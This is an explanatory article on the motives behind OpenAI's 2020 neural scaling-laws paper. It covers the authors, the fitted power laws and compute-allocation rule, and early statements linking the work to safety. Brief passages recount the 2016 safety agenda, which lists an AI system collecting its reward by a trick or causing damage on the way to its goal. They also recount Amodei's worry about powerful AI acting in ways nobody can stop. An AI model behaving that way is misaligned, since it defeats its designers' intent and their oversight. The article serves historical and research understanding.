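# Safety motivations behind OpenAI's 2020 neural scaling-laws research

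## Who did the 2020 scaling-law research?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the best-known scaling laws for language in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, released in January 2020. All ten authors worked with OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT. Their main finding was that language models' errors shrink along smooth, predictable curves as the models grow.

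Four of the ten researchers later helped to found Anthropic, a rival company, and some of Anthropic's founders say that the scaling work was safety work. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, one of them places it within "the safety team" that Dario Amodei started at OpenAI. But the team also advised developers with a fixed amount of computing power to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop early. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Anyone who wanted a more capable language model could use that advice, whatever they thought about safety, so it is fair to ask how much the team's fear of what powerful AI might do motivated the research.

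### The quantities in the paper

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The team's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and words in the training text averaged about 1.4 tokens each. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. These adjustable numbers are called parameters, and their count is the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words.

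A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, but no model can reach that because people don't write that predictably. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20.

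Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The team estimated it at about six operations per parameter per training token. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. On their usual schedule of 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens per step, a model with a billion parameters would need roughly nine petaflop/s-days.

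### The ten authors

A note in the paper lists the contributions. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research and share first place on the author list. Tom Henighan ran the experiments with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. These served as a comparison for the Transformer, the paper's main subject, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford wrote the fast Transformer code. Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford built the text datasets. Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project".

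The two leaders, Kaplan and McCandlish, were physicists. Kaplan, the only author with a second affiliation, was a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* says he has a Harvard doctorate in physics and was a research consultant at OpenAI. The evidence for McCandlish's background is thinner. NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*, a profile from an aggregator and therefore a less reliable source, says he has a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics. Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*, a Hebrew-language profile of Anthropic's founders, also places him at Stanford, saying he and Kaplan worked together there in their student years. That roughly fits Kaplan's career, since he was a postdoctoral researcher at SLAC, Stanford's accelerator laboratory, from 2009. Amodei studied physics as an undergraduate before earning a Princeton doctorate that some accounts call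 biophysics and others computational neuroscience.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" shows the influence of physics training. It compares its equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following any single molecule, and expresses hope for a "statistical mechanics" that would explain the regularities it reports. One founder with a physics background suggests in Anthropic's recording that temperament mattered too. The founder says AI researchers had learned from the field's past slumps to distrust ambitious ideas, whereas physicists were arrogant enough to pursue grand schemes. This account flatters physicists, but it helps explain why newcomers would look for simple laws across many orders of magnitude when most of the field was tinkering with designs.

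When asked why he worked on AI, Kaplan said, at least half-jokingly, that he had become bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei had kept showing him what AI models could do until he was convinced, and Kaplan then helped recruit McCandlish. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* reports that Kaplan had once shared a house in San Francisco with Amodei and his sister Daniela.

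Four of the others, Radford, Wu, Child and Amodei, had co-written the 2019 paper on GPT-2, the OpenAI language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The scaling team reused GPT-2's method of splitting text into tokens and expanded its dataset to 20.3 million documents. These were web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had marked as worthwhile. Whatever its leaders intended, the project also drew on people and tools from OpenAI's effort to build better language models, so it is hard to infer a single motive from the author list.

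### What "safety" meant to them

Of the ten, Amodei had the clearest record in AI safety before 2020. He described the underlying worry in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. AI systems keep getting more powerful, he said, and at some point may be more capable than humans in general and able to act with considerable independence. If their builders have not aligned that independence with what people want, the systems might do something frightening that nobody can stop, perhaps even something that threatens humanity. Amodei called this "an argument with many steps" and claimed only that it seemed potentially legitimate and that the stakes were high.

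He was speaking two years after the scaling paper. A better guide to his earlier thinking is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others, mostly while he was at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. That paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other errors of implementation. It sets out five research problems:

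- how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal;
- how to stop it from collecting its reward by a trick;
- how to supervise it when human judgment is expensive;
- how to let it explore without disaster;
- how to keep it reliable in situations unlike its training.

None of these requires a machine smarter than people, and that was deliberate. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) announced the paper as joint work led by Google Brain, with researchers from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford.

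In Anthropic's recording, one of the founders says the 2016 paper was "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that reasonable people could accept and to get credible authors from several institutions to sign. He recalls talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support. He concedes that the problems have not held up well, and values the paper more as an exercise in building consensus. If he is right, then four years before the scaling laws, Amodei and his friends had already used a technical paper to get researchers to consider safety. That makes their similar claim about the 2020 paper more believable, but does not prove it.

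Brown also had some earlier involvement in AI safety. Globes reports that he and Amodei both helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model towards outputs that people prefer. In the founders' conversation, a speaker whose story matches Brown's remembers telling his advisers in 2016 that he wanted to help with AI safety but was not great at mathematics. Some of them said he would need to be very good at decision theory, but OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering.

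Safety as internet companies usually mean it, preventing abuse by customers, came later. Daniela Amodei, who had managed teams doing this work at the payments company Stripe, recalls having to ask her colleagues whether they had heard of "trust and safety". By then they had built GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2.

### The people thanked

The authors also thank eleven people for discussions and for comments on drafts. Christiano worked at OpenAI on training AI systems from human judgments, with safety as the aim. Olah, who had moved there from Google, was trying to reverse-engineer neural networks so that people could understand what happens inside them. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, ran OpenAI's policy work, and Danny Hernandez measured trends in the computing power and efficiency of AI for the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was another author of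 the GPT-2 paper. Ajeya Cotra was outside OpenAI, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and was working on a forecast of when AI might transform the world economy. The other five were Shan Carter, Ethan Dyer, Jason Eisner, Jacob Hilton and Brice Ménard.

The list shows that people who cared about safety, policy and forecasting knew about the results before the public did. It also suggests motives beyond engineering, since a paper meant purely as engineering advice would have had less need of comments from a policy director and a forecaster at a charity. But people thank readers for all sorts of reasons, and Sutskever's name fits an engineering project as well as it fits a safety one.

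### Who went to Anthropic

Accounts differ on how many people founded Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, based on the prospectus for the company's 2026 share sale, lists seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. In 2022, Daniela Amodei also said that seven people had moved over together from OpenAI. Some lists add an eighth, Ben Mann, an engineer who had worked on GPT-3.

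If Anthropic is counted as having seven founders, four of them co-wrote the scaling paper and two more, Clark and Olah, are thanked in it. The seventh, Daniela Amodei, is not named in the paper, but she remembers running some of OpenAI's technical teams, including the scaling organisation.

Six of the ten authors, Henighan, Chess, Child, Gray, Radford and Wu, did not found Anthropic. Henighan joined it early and, like Hernandez, co-wrote its first papers in 2021. OpenAI's 2023 credits for GPT-4 still listed Chess, Gray, Radford and Wu. The two leaders, their supervisor and Brown left to start Anthropic, but most of the people who wrote the code and gathered the data did not go with them, so it is an exaggeration to say that the scaling-law team left to start the company. When Anthropic's founders explain why "we" studied scaling, they speak for the people who directed the work, but not obviously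 for Radford or Gray.

### From 2016 to early 2021

The group came together in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei moves to OpenAI the same summer; Brown and Clark also join that year. |
| 2018 | Brown returns to OpenAI after a spell at Google. Olah and Daniela Amodei join, by Mint's dates, and so does McCandlish, by NeuronFeed's. |
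| December 2018 | McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei publish a study of how much data a model should process at each training step, on which the scaling paper later draws. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and at first holds back the largest version for fear of misuse. |
| January 2020 | The ten authors release the scaling-laws paper. |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. |
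| December 2020 | The Amodeis and several colleagues leave OpenAI, according to The New Indian Express. |
| January 2021 | The departing group founds Anthropic. |

Accounts differ slightly on the last two dates. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) puts the founding in February 2021, while The New Indian Express reports that the company started four weeks after the December departures. January fits better with Daniela Amodei's recollection of "the beginning of 2021".

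Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises a longer investigation by the journalist Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence for that account but also a struggle over power and recognition. Part of the struggle, in 2018 and 2019, was over who controlled the language-model projects. Amodei was a key figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 and apparently tried to keep Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, from having much influence over them. If Hagey is right, Amodei was competing for control of OpenAI's language models at about the time the scaling research team he supervised was working out how such models improve with size.

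## What did the paper measure, and what did it predict?

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models to find out how they improve with size, changing one or two factors at a time and recording the loss. The largest model had about two million times as many parameters as the smallest. The team then looked for the simplest equations that fit the results and used them to predict the performance of much larger models.

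### The models and the text

The team trained nearly all its models as Transformers, and trained all of them on WebText2, an enlarged version of the GPT-2 dataset with about 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss on 660 million tokens held out from training, so a model could not score well by memorising its training text. Each model processed up to 1,024 tokens at a time, a window called the context. To test the effect of limited data, the team also trained models on subsets of the dataset, the smallest with about 22 million tokens. They varied the network shape, context length, and batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.

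The team left "embedding" parameters out of its count of model size because the results then fell on a much cleaner line. These parameters make up two tables, one that turns each of the 50,257 tokens into a list of numbers and another for positions in the context. The length of each token's list is the network's width. A Transformer is a stack of layers that each pass on a list of this length for every token, and in the standard design the layers hold about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters. A single layer of width 8 would give 768, the size of the smallest model, and 48 layers of width 1,600 give about 1.5 billion. Leaving out the tables makes little difference for the big models, but at width 8 they would hold about 410,000 numbers, over 500 times as many as the 768 that count.

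### Three straight lines

A power law ties one quantity to a fixed power of another. The simplest ones in the paper have the form

L = (k/x)^α

where L is the loss, x is whatever the developer increases, k is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. Doubling x multiplies the loss by 2^−α, wherever x started. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log k − α log x, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies instead of adding, a power law is a straight line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it. The team tried other curves, such as logarithms, and found that power laws fitted visibly better.

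"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted a line for each of three factors that might limit a model's performance: its number of parameters (N), its number of training tokens (D) and its training compute (C_min, explained below).

| Limiting factor | Fitted law | Doubling it multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
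| Training tokens | L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days (PF-days) | L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050 | 0.97 | about a million times |

L(N) describes models trained on plenty of text almost to convergence, the point at which further training stops helping. It gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and about 2.4 for one with a billion. At those losses, the smaller model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 1 in 55, and the larger one about 1 in 11.

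The team derived L(D) by training a single network of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the data of different sizes, stopping each time its loss on held-back text stopped falling. L(D) has the least support of the three laws because the team claims it over only a little more than a hundredfold range of data, compared with a millionfold range of parameters and a hundred-millionfold range of compute. The large constants in the three laws have no deeper meaning, since they would change if the text were split into tokens differently.

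The compute law takes more explaining because the training runs wasted different amounts of compute. Training with a very large batch takes fewer steps but wastes compute, because beyond a certain batch size, more text adds little new information. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had studied this critical batch size in their December 2018 paper. In the language models, it depended on the loss and not directly on the model's size. The fitted formula puts it at about 40,000 tokens when the loss is 6 and about a million when the loss is 3. The team used a batch of half a million tokens for most runs. By this estimate, training a model to a loss of 6 wasted over nine-tenths of the compute, and training one to a loss of 3 wasted about a third.

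C_min corrects for that waste by estimating the compute that would have reached the same loss with small batches. The correction lowers the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. The line the team recommended for predictions is therefore partly a calculation rather than a direct measurement of the compute the runs used.

### How fast is that?

The log-log axes can mislead by making the loss seem to fall steadily. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that on the compute graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute, from about 10^−7 to 10^−1 PF-days. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute has to rise as the twentieth power of accuracy. Forethought calls this "poor but predictable scaling". Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged diminishing returns, which their own exponents clearly show.

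But halving the total loss may be the wrong measure of progress, because part of the loss can never be removed and a developer can only hope to reduce the rest. The team illustrated this by imagining a random string of tokens attached to every passage. The string would raise every model's loss by the same amount, which no model could reduce, so any given improvement would be a smaller proportion of the total.

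Nobody knew the lowest achievable loss. If it were 1.7, the paper's rough guess, a model whose loss fell from 3 to 2.35 would have eliminated half its avoidable loss. According to L(C_min), that would take about 130 times as much compute, which is a large increase but far less than a million times.

### Size and data together

Developers usually increase size and data together, so they need to know what happens when one lags behind. The team combined the two laws in a single equation:

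L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N is again the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. N_c and D_c are constants that set the scale, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data. The best fit had α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. When the team fitted data alone, the data exponent was 0.095, which gives some idea of how much these estimates vary with the fit.

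With unlimited text, the D_c/D term vanishes and the loss depends only on model size. With unlimited parameters, the other term vanishes and the loss depends only on data. Between these extremes, the larger term has more influence. For a model with a billion parameters trained on the full 23 billion tokens, the equation predicts a loss of about 2.37, barely above the 2.32 it predicts for unlimited text. With a tenth of the text, it predicts 2.62. Making the model ten times bigger without adding text lowers that only to 2.54, so a developer would reduce the loss more by keeping the smaller model and finding the missing text.

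The extra loss comes from overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training text that don't hold elsewhere. The amount of overfitting depends on the ratio N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model eight times bigger therefore needs only about five times as much text to avoid the extra loss. A billion-parameter model needs about 23 billion tokens, which was roughly all the text the team had.

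Joel Hestness and colleagues had reported similar power laws in 2017, but they had concluded that data should grow faster than the model. The OpenAI team found that the model should grow faster than the data. The team chose the form of its equation partly on principle. It had to still hold if the vocabulary changed, reduce to the simple laws at the extremes, and make overfitting shrink in proportion to 1/D when text was plentiful. The team admitted that the last requirement had weaker theoretical support. The fit was excellent except on the smallest subset, where a full pass through the text took only 40 updates.

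### What made little difference

To test how much design matters, the team held the number of parameters fixed and varied the network's depth, width, and the internal dimensions of its layers. The loss changed by only a few percent. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

A 3% difference in loss is larger than it sounds, because the exponents are so small. Under the team's own law, cutting the parameters by about a third would raise loss by 3%, and reversing that rise through compute alone would take about 1.8 times as much compute. An engineer would welcome that saving but could make it only once, whereas increasing model size kept lowering loss across a millionfold range.

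The kind of network mattered more than its proportions. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of the context, where there is little earlier text to use, but fell behind on later ones. The finding about proportions therefore applies to variations within the Transformer family and does not show that design is irrelevant.

The team also tested the models on text unlike their training data, including books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in parallel as the models grew. It depended almost entirely on a model's loss on WebText2, the kind of text used in training. A small model that had finished training and a big one stopped halfway did about equally well on other text if they had the same loss on WebText2. The WebText2 loss was therefore useful for predicting loss on other text, but neither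 loss directly measures what a model can do.

### How to spend a compute budget

The compute law assumes that somebody has spent the compute well. On a fixed budget, a model twice the size can read only half as much text. To decide between size and text, the team fitted an equation to the models' progress during training:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S

S_min is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size much as C_min is. S_c is a constant of about 2,100, and α_S is about 0.76. The N term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the S_min term is the extra loss that further training would remove.

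Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 5%, while doubling the steps cuts the training term by about 41%. Early in a run, more training lowers the loss a lot for the compute it uses. Later, so little of the training term remains that even a 41% cut lowers the loss less than a slightly bigger model would. For a fixed amount of compute, the lowest loss comes from stopping training when the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

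This rule means stopping training while the model is still improving. The team estimated that researchers usually continued until the loss was within about 2% of the level where it would stop falling. Following the rule would reach the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, about an eighth of the updates and 65% less compute. This works because big models learn more from each token. The team found that the smallest model able to reach a given loss needed almost a hundred times as much text as a very large one.

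As the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text. With ten times the compute, the best model has about 5.4 times the parameters and trains on about 1.9 times the text, and the loss should fall to about 0.89 of what it was. The number of training steps grows only as C^0.03, so nearly all the extra text can go into larger batches, which many processors can handle in parallel.

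The paper also gives the constants, so anyone can calculate the model size and amount of training data for a given compute budget. For one PF-day, the formulas give 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. For a thousand PF-days, they give about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, far beyond anything the team had trained. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute.

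The team estimated the size exponent in two ways, reading it off the best runs (0.73) and deriving it from the equation for training progress (0.71). The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both figures come from largely the same runs and would share any fault in them. DeepMind's 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, put the exponent at about 0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to a fault the runs did share, which was leaving embedding parameters out of the counts for such small models.

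The paper's forecast, L(C_min), depends on its rule for allocating compute. L(C_min) is the loss of the best model that can be trained with a given amount of compute, so nobody can work it out without finding the best way to allocate that compute. A forecaster who assumed the usual training habits would have overestimated the compute needed for any given loss by a factor of almost three. Both safety forecasting and product-building would therefore need the allocation rule, so its presence in the paper is weak evidence about why the team wrote it.

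### Where the laws run out

The team saw no sign that the lines were bending at the upper end, and they expected larger models to do better than any they had tested. "At present we do not have a solid theoretical understanding," they wrote of their proposed laws, and they called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". This seriously limits forecasting, because without knowing why the lines have been straight so far, no one can tell where they will bend.

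*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still treats why the loss follows power laws, and what sets the exponents, as open questions. A popular suggestion is that the pattern comes from the data, since language itself has many power laws, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its frequency rank.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) maintain that no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponents of any modern language model. They offer a theory that does so when data is the limit, using two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance, and the second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and matched experiments on two datasets. If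 it holds up more widely, it will explain the scaling law for data, but not those for parameters or compute.

The paper also lists more practical caveats. The team had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) for runs that stop early, although their main advice was to stop early. They had not tried different ways of suppressing overfitting, and they did not trust their formula for the critical batch size far outside the range they had measured.

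Researchers soon tested the extrapolation on larger models. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the compute trend continued for another factor of a hundred with only small deviations. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind researchers fitted a line to models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Their largest model, Gopher, however, clearly missed that line on many kinds of text, though not on a collection of old books. They thought that either Gopher had been trained too briefly or the trend was changing. Undertraining now looks more likely, because the 2020 allocation rule called for too little training text.

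Kaplan and colleagues found one limit by comparing two of their own laws. Under their allocation rule, the amount of text grows slowly with compute, at about C^0.26 when calculated for a single pass through the data. The data law, L(D), limits how much any model can learn from that text, so the lowest possible loss falls only as about C^−0.03. Under the compute law, L(C_min), loss falls faster, as C^−0.050. On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Past the crossing, a model that followed the compute law would have to learn more from its text than the data law allows.

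The team put the crossing at around 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, with a loss of about 1.7. They warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. A trillion parameters is nearly 700 times the size of their largest model, so the problem was not urgent, but the laws had to break down there or earlier. The advice to put size ahead of text thus came with an expiry date. (Had text grown as C^0.50, as in the 2022 correction, the limit would have fallen as about C^−0.048 and the lines would have run almost parallel.)

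They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which Transformers have extracted all the reliable information in written language, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the lowest achievable loss. A model at that level would typically give the right token a probability of between 1 in 5 and 1 in 6. This deserves no more confidence than a conjecture, because small changes in the exponents greatly shift the location of the crossing.

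### Images, video and mathematics

The earlier 2020 paper ended with the question of which of its results were specific to language. That October, nineteen OpenAI researchers, including seven of the earlier paper's ten authors, took up the question in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They trained Transformers to predict small web images, video clips, pictures paired with captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems, one token at a time. A token could be the strength of one colour in one pixel or a single character of an answer.

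The same kind of curve fitted everywhere, with one addition:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the compute, x_0 sets the scale, and L_∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. For tiny images of 8 × 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters came so close to the floor that the team called them nearly perfect. The law was most likely to fail this close to the floor, but the part of the loss above the floor kept falling along a straight line. The team still could not estimate a floor for language, even with results from GPT-3.

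The exponents for loss varied considerably. Doubling the parameters cut the avoidable loss by about 15% for 8 × 8 pixel images and about 9% for 32 × 32 pixel images. But the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain. Henighan and colleagues had not expected this consistency, and took it as support for using compute mainly to train bigger models. However, they had counted parameters the same way as before and had skipped the correction for batch size, so the agreement could partly reflect a shared method.

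Two further experiments compared loss with other measures of performance. The team took models that had learned to generate small images and trained them briefly to label photographs instead. Larger models were better at labelling, even at sizes where the loss for generating images had almost stopped falling, so a very small improvement in loss could still come with a lot of useful learning. In mathematics, models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on problems harder than any they had trained on, so size helped with those problems only by improving performance on the ordinary ones.

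The follow-up also offered a less dramatic explanation for the crossing lines. As models grow, they learn more from each piece of text the first time they see it. Eventually they will learn almost everything from a single pass, and then a bigger model can't help much. A blog post from the time, *the scaling inconsistency*, compares this to a quarry. Better machinery gets the stone out faster, but once it gets nearly all of it, getting more stone requires a bigger quarry. On this view, the compute curve would bend to follow L(D), and text would replace model size as the main constraint. Henighan and colleagues presented this only as a plausible hypothesis. Their graph shows how uncertain the projection is, since changing one exponent by 5% moves the lines a long way.

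McCandlish and Kaplan again led the research. According to the list of contributions, Dario Amodei "advocated for a broad study of scaling laws for generative modeling", but the list doesn't include his reasons.

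## What reasons did the team give at the time?

The record of what the researchers and their colleagues said between 2018 and 2020 is patchy, but it is better evidence of the team's motives than later recollections. When the scaling-laws paper came out in January 2020, nobody had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so nobody had to explain the origins of a rival company. The authors gave no safety reason in the paper, but in 2018 three of them had given one for an earlier study, and in 2020 a colleague counted their team among OpenAI's safety teams.

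### The paper itself

Kaplan and colleagues gave scientific and practical reasons for their work. They wrote that language was a good subject for studying AI because people can express and check almost any reasoning task in words, and there is so much text to learn from. They offered their equations as a predictive framework and likened them to the ideal gas law. The practical reason was to help developers use a fixed compute budget better.

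The team also suggested further research, some of it scientific and some practical. They wanted to test the laws on images, audio and video, and to find a theory that would explain the laws. They also wanted better ways to split a large network across many processors, and they suggested growing networks during training to save compute. The last two ideas would mostly interest someone planning to build a bigger model.

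The closest the team came to a warning was a remark in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" that a smoothly falling loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. The paper compared this to the economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which technologies will appear next. Such hidden changes could alarm people worried about dangerous AI, but the paper concluded only that researchers should check whether a lower loss makes models better at useful language tasks.

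The appendices contain no safety reason either. They consist of a summary of the fitted laws, the derivation of the allocation rule, a list of caveats and some extra graphs. The closest thing to a motive is the advice that a model smaller than the optimal size takes less compute to run after training, while a larger one needs fewer training steps. The caveats cover matters such as learning rates and batch sizes, and none mentions accidents or misuse. The paper cites no work on AI safety, not even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei had co-written.

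This silence about safety is weak evidence about why the authors wanted to know how models scale. Researchers seldom explain in technical papers why they care about the subject, and one who feared powerful AI would have needed the same measurements as one who wanted to build it. The silence is better evidence about how the authors hoped to affect their readers, because they would surely have mentioned safety if they had written the paper mainly to make other researchers worry about it.

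### The Foresight team

The fullest account from the period is a podcast interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle large problems, published it on 22 May 2020, four months after the scaling-laws paper and about seven months before the departures from OpenAI. The interviewer, Arden Koehler, introduced Hernandez as a research scientist on OpenAI's Foresight team, "one of the safety teams". Later in the interview, Hernandez named "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" as one of Foresight's papers, so the paper was linked to a safety team before Anthropic existed.

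The label was Koehler's, but Hernandez accepted it. He described three other teams alongside his own. Reflection, led by Christiano, worked on getting AI systems to learn well from human feedback and do what people really want. Clarity tried to make networks interpretable, and had just released a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several well-known models respond to. A third team studied safe exploration, such as how a cleaning robot can learn its way around a house without breaking vases. Hernandez said that Reflection's work was what people usually think of as AI safety, but that it was too abstract to appeal to everybody and was not OpenAI's only safety work.

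When Koehler asked what Foresight did, Hernandez said that it tried to understand the science underlying machine learning and the large trends in the field. He said the results should inform research agendas, policymakers, people in industry, and people deciding whether to work on AI at all. He also gave a different sort of reason, which was that the team was mostly former physicists and "physicists just want to understand things". Most of machine learning was driven by competition for the best score, he said. He thought this was a fine way to advance a field, since scores are easy to measure and higher ones are economically useful, but that it produced less understanding.

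At the time the team had three physicists, two theoretical and one experimental. The experimental physicist was Henighan, a co-author of the scaling-laws paper, who became excited about applying to OpenAI because of an 80,000 Hours podcast. The theorists sound like Kaplan and McCandlish, though Hernandez did not name them. Hernandez did say that his friend Brown, another co-author, had long ago persuaded him to read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines much smarter than people. This is one more sign of Brown's early interest in safety, but it does not establish why he wrote fast Transformer code.

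As Hernandez saw it, some people were calling AI the most important technology in the world, while others distrusted all speculation and wanted to discuss only what AI could already do. He thought a measured trend gave both groups data to examine. He said that one of the most reliable ways to forecast is to assume that a trend will continue, while keeping some idea of what would stop it. He also suggested that people decide in advance what would change their minds, such as whether a 1% chance that AI would transform science within ten years would be enough to make them work on it, or whether they would need 10%.

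Foresight wrote its blog posts for any decision-maker, including politicians and chief executives. Hernandez noted that Clark and Brockman had both testified about AI before committees of Congress. Clark was urging governments to measure AI progress themselves, and Foresight tried to provide good examples and do the parts that required too much expertise for a government to take on. Its members also answered the policy team's technical questions.

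Koehler then asked how closely OpenAI connected safety with capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. Hernandez said that predicting better "both puts you into a safer space and a more capable space". He said developers want several things from a system, such as low cost, safety and capability, and he thought it more useful to ask how much effort they put into each. In his view, the more they cared about making the system go well, the more likely it was to go well. He found it hard to separate safety from capabilities any further than that.

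Koehler also raised the concern that people who might go into AI hardware in order to influence it could, if they succeeded, speed up AI and leave less time for safety research. Hernandez replied that a similar argument would count against most AI research. He said that a world able to coordinate a slowdown sounded amazing, but that it seemed so remote that he generally left it out of his thinking. So at least one member of the team had considered the objection by May 2020 and was not much moved by it.

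Hernandez did not co-write the scaling-laws paper, although he is thanked in it for his comments. He also had a reason to play up safety in the interview, because he was recruiting for his team from an audience that cared about risks from AI. But he hardly did so, which is partly why his account is believable. When asked to describe Foresight, he talked about rigour, understanding and informing decisions, and it was Koehler who kept returning to safety.

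### From counting compute to predicting performance

The scaling-laws research was one of several attempts by this group to measure what drives AI progress. In three other studies, from 2018 and 2020, OpenAI's researchers were more open about their purposes.

#### AI and compute, May 2018

The first was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Amodei and Hernandez estimated how much compute had gone into training well-known AI systems. They counted the arithmetic operations when a network had been described in enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that a third of the processors' capacity had gone to useful work. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that revived interest in neural networks, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 PF-days. The post's main graph, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows the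 compute in the largest training runs growing more than 300,000-fold after 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, the figure recorded in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) a day after the post appeared.) According to an addendum, it had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

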